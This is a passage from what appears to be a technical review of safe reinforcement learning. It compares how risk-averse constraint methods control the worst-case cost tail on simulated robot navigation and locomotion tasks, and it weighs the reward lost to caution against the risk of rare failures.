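Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts whether the robot will enter a hazard. In some of them, the agent pursued reward only where the critic predicted safety.
- Four runs added the remaining cost budget to the state and replaced the reward with a penalty once the robot had overspent.
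- Twelve runs adjusted the multiplier on cost using the ten most recent episodes. The signal was either their CVaR or their mean plus k standard deviations.
- Nine runs used a critic that learns 32 quantiles of future cost and penalises the highest ones.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost above about 130. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, the cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

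These results are poor evidence about the mean-variance surrogate. The runs that used the mean plus k standard deviations used it only to adjust the weight on cost. The policy still learned from a critic that predicted mean cost, so training did not directly reward lower variance. A standard deviation estimated from ten episodes is also very noisy. Only 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, completed the standard 100-episode test, and the results for the other runs come from training logs.

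The safety requirement also cannot fully explain the failures. The hazards on PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that starts clear of them and stays still would earn almost no reward and incur almost no cost. The trained policies earned about as little reward and had a far worse cost tail. Training therefore missed an available safe policy, whatever reward the best safe policy could have earned.

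### Locomotion tasks

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours actions of uncertain value. They also tested WCSAC with its original Normal critic. Each table entry gives the reward, then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC | WCSAC |
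|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255; 597 | 2,868; 0 | 2,756; 0 |
| Ant | 2,909; 6.1 | 2,656; 0.9 | −683; 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,273; 6.8 | 1,617; 10.7 | 481; 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1,164; 97 | 877; 1.0 | 1,016; 180 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within the limit in every run except one on Walker2d, where it narrowly missed. WCSAC did so in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Ant its reward was negative. It missed the limit in at least one run on each of the other two tasks.

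WCSAC's failures do not show that the Normal formula was at fault, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's multiplier at 5, whereas the original algorithm adjusts it during training. For OQ-SAC, they chose a value between 20 and 30 for each task. When Keswani and colleagues tested the later version of WCSAC, with a quantile critic and an adjustable multiplier, it earned a reward of 2,846 on Ant with a mean cost of 10.6.

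Simpler methods could also meet the tail limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with a mean-cost limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, and its tail cost met the original limit of 25 on both tasks, with rewards of 1,693 and 1,000 respectively. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. Each of these results is from a single training run. OQ-SAC also stayed safe on both tasks when it penalised the mean instead of the tail, and on Hopper this version got a higher reward than the full method.

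### Why navigation might be harder

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail while keeping its reward if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every test episode and still earned a high reward. On PointGoal2 its safe episodes earned almost nothing, and on PointButton1 only 7 per cent of episodes were both safe and rewarding. This difference makes sense because a running robot can avoid cost by slowing down slightly, but a navigating robot may have hazards between it and its goal.

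This explanation is partly circular, however. A policy's tail can stay within the limit only if nearly all of its episodes are safe or narrowly unsafe, so a successful policy with high reward will almost always have many safe, rewarding episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured how often these episodes occurred after training, so a designer cannot use that frequency to predict which tasks will be difficult before training.

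They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

In this sample, the policy with one hazard earns a high reward and just satisfies a chance constraint with ε = 0.1, but it fails Tetteh and Fleming's CVaR constraint, which requires the worst tenth of episodes to average at most 25. A designer who cares only about how often violations occur could accept the policy if it also passed a larger test.

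The trend is suggestive, but the two-hazard result does not fit it, and the multiplier stayed the same throughout, so the agent never became more cautious as hazards increased. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a similar weakness in the main comparison. Methods controlled the tail only on locomotion tasks, so they could not separate the effect of the cost structure from other differences between running and navigation. Most results also rest on three or fewer training runs, and each run's tail estimate is based on ten episodes.

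### Navigation results that point the other way

Other studies have controlled the tail on navigation tasks with a moderate loss of reward. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested their own method, ORAC, alongside WCSAC with a quantile critic. OQ-SAC is based on ORAC. They used ten training runs per method and a cost limit of 10. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35.1, but the average cost in its worst quarter of episodes was 31. ORAC reduced that average to 10.0 and still earned 32.8, a loss of 7 per cent. On PointButton1, ORAC lost 23 per cent of the reward, and the average cost in its worst quarter of episodes remained slightly above the limit.

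Their tasks were easier in some respects. Episodes lasted 400 steps instead of 1,000, and the constraint covered the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth. They also trained for five million steps, compared with one million in most of Tetteh and Fleming's main experiments. Longer training may therefore help reduce the navigation failures.

Keswani and colleagues provide indirect evidence from the standard version of PointGoal1, where WCSAC with a quantile critic had a mean cost of 3.2. Since costs cannot be negative, its worst tenth of episodes averaged at most 32, close to the limit of 25 and far below Tetteh and Fleming's figures. Its reward was 5.5, much lower than SAC-Lagrangian's 15.0. Keswani and colleagues also argue that a stricter CVaR level lowers cost without hurting reward, but they judged cost by its mean and tested no level stricter than the worst fifth.

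Caution also reduced performance when McCarthy and colleagues trained agents to manage a building's energy through random power cuts. The agents could not prevent the cuts, only store electricity in advance. Bringing the worst 5 per cent of episodes within the comfort limit more than doubled the penalty the agents incurred for drawing power from the grid.

### Caution during exploration

A cautious agent can lose reward even when the best policy satisfies every constraint. McCarthy and colleagues built a maze with a cost limit of 5 and two routes to the goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but this rises to 20 when a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, so it satisfies a limit on the mean.

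The long route satisfies the chance, CVaR and Cantelli constraints at any ε, because its cost never varies. Yet WCSAC found it in only 60 per cent of training runs, and in 30 per cent when the chance of a guard was 10 per cent. In other runs the agent took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored it too little. ORAC, which explores with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, found the long route in 100 and 80 per cent of runs respectively. The lost performance came from how the agent learned, so loosening the constraint would be the wrong fix.

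### The argument for leaving reward unused

Critics of the Cantelli surrogate can point to Canary, which earned less than half of CPO's reward on two of its three tasks. Defenders can reply that the lost reward is known, but the risk from an underestimated tail is not. A few hundred test episodes are enough to measure reward well because it appears in every episode, whereas a rare catastrophe may not appear until after deployment.

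The comparison also depends on whether a violation is reversible. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* contrasts an office that gets a little too warm with an airliner that crashes. Letting the office warm up to save money is reasonable, but saving fuel on a flight that crashes is not a benefit. Average reward can therefore overstate how much performance is lost to caution, because some of the reward lost under a stricter constraint may come from unsafe episodes. Comparing rewards only in safe episodes would avoid this.

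The defenders' argument is much more convincing when failures are very damaging, because the designer then needs far more testing to show that a bolder policy is worth the risk. As a rough example, suppose a cautious policy earns 80 per episode and almost never fails, while a bolder one earns 100, and a failure does damage worth 10,000. The bolder policy is better only if it fails in fewer than one episode in 500. The designer could establish that with 95 per cent confidence by running about 1,500 fresh test episodes without a failure, provided that deployment resembles the tests. If a failure did damage worth 10 million, the designer would need about 1.5 million such episodes.

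Where testing is easy, a designer can recover some of the reward lost to caution. In a separate test on IcyLake, Tangri and Calliess found that Canary's violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of the threshold they had set. A designer who needs a rate of at most 2 per cent could therefore train with ε = 0.04 and check the final policy on new episodes. The safety claim would then rest on that check, because Cantelli's inequality would guarantee only a rate of at most 4 per cent.
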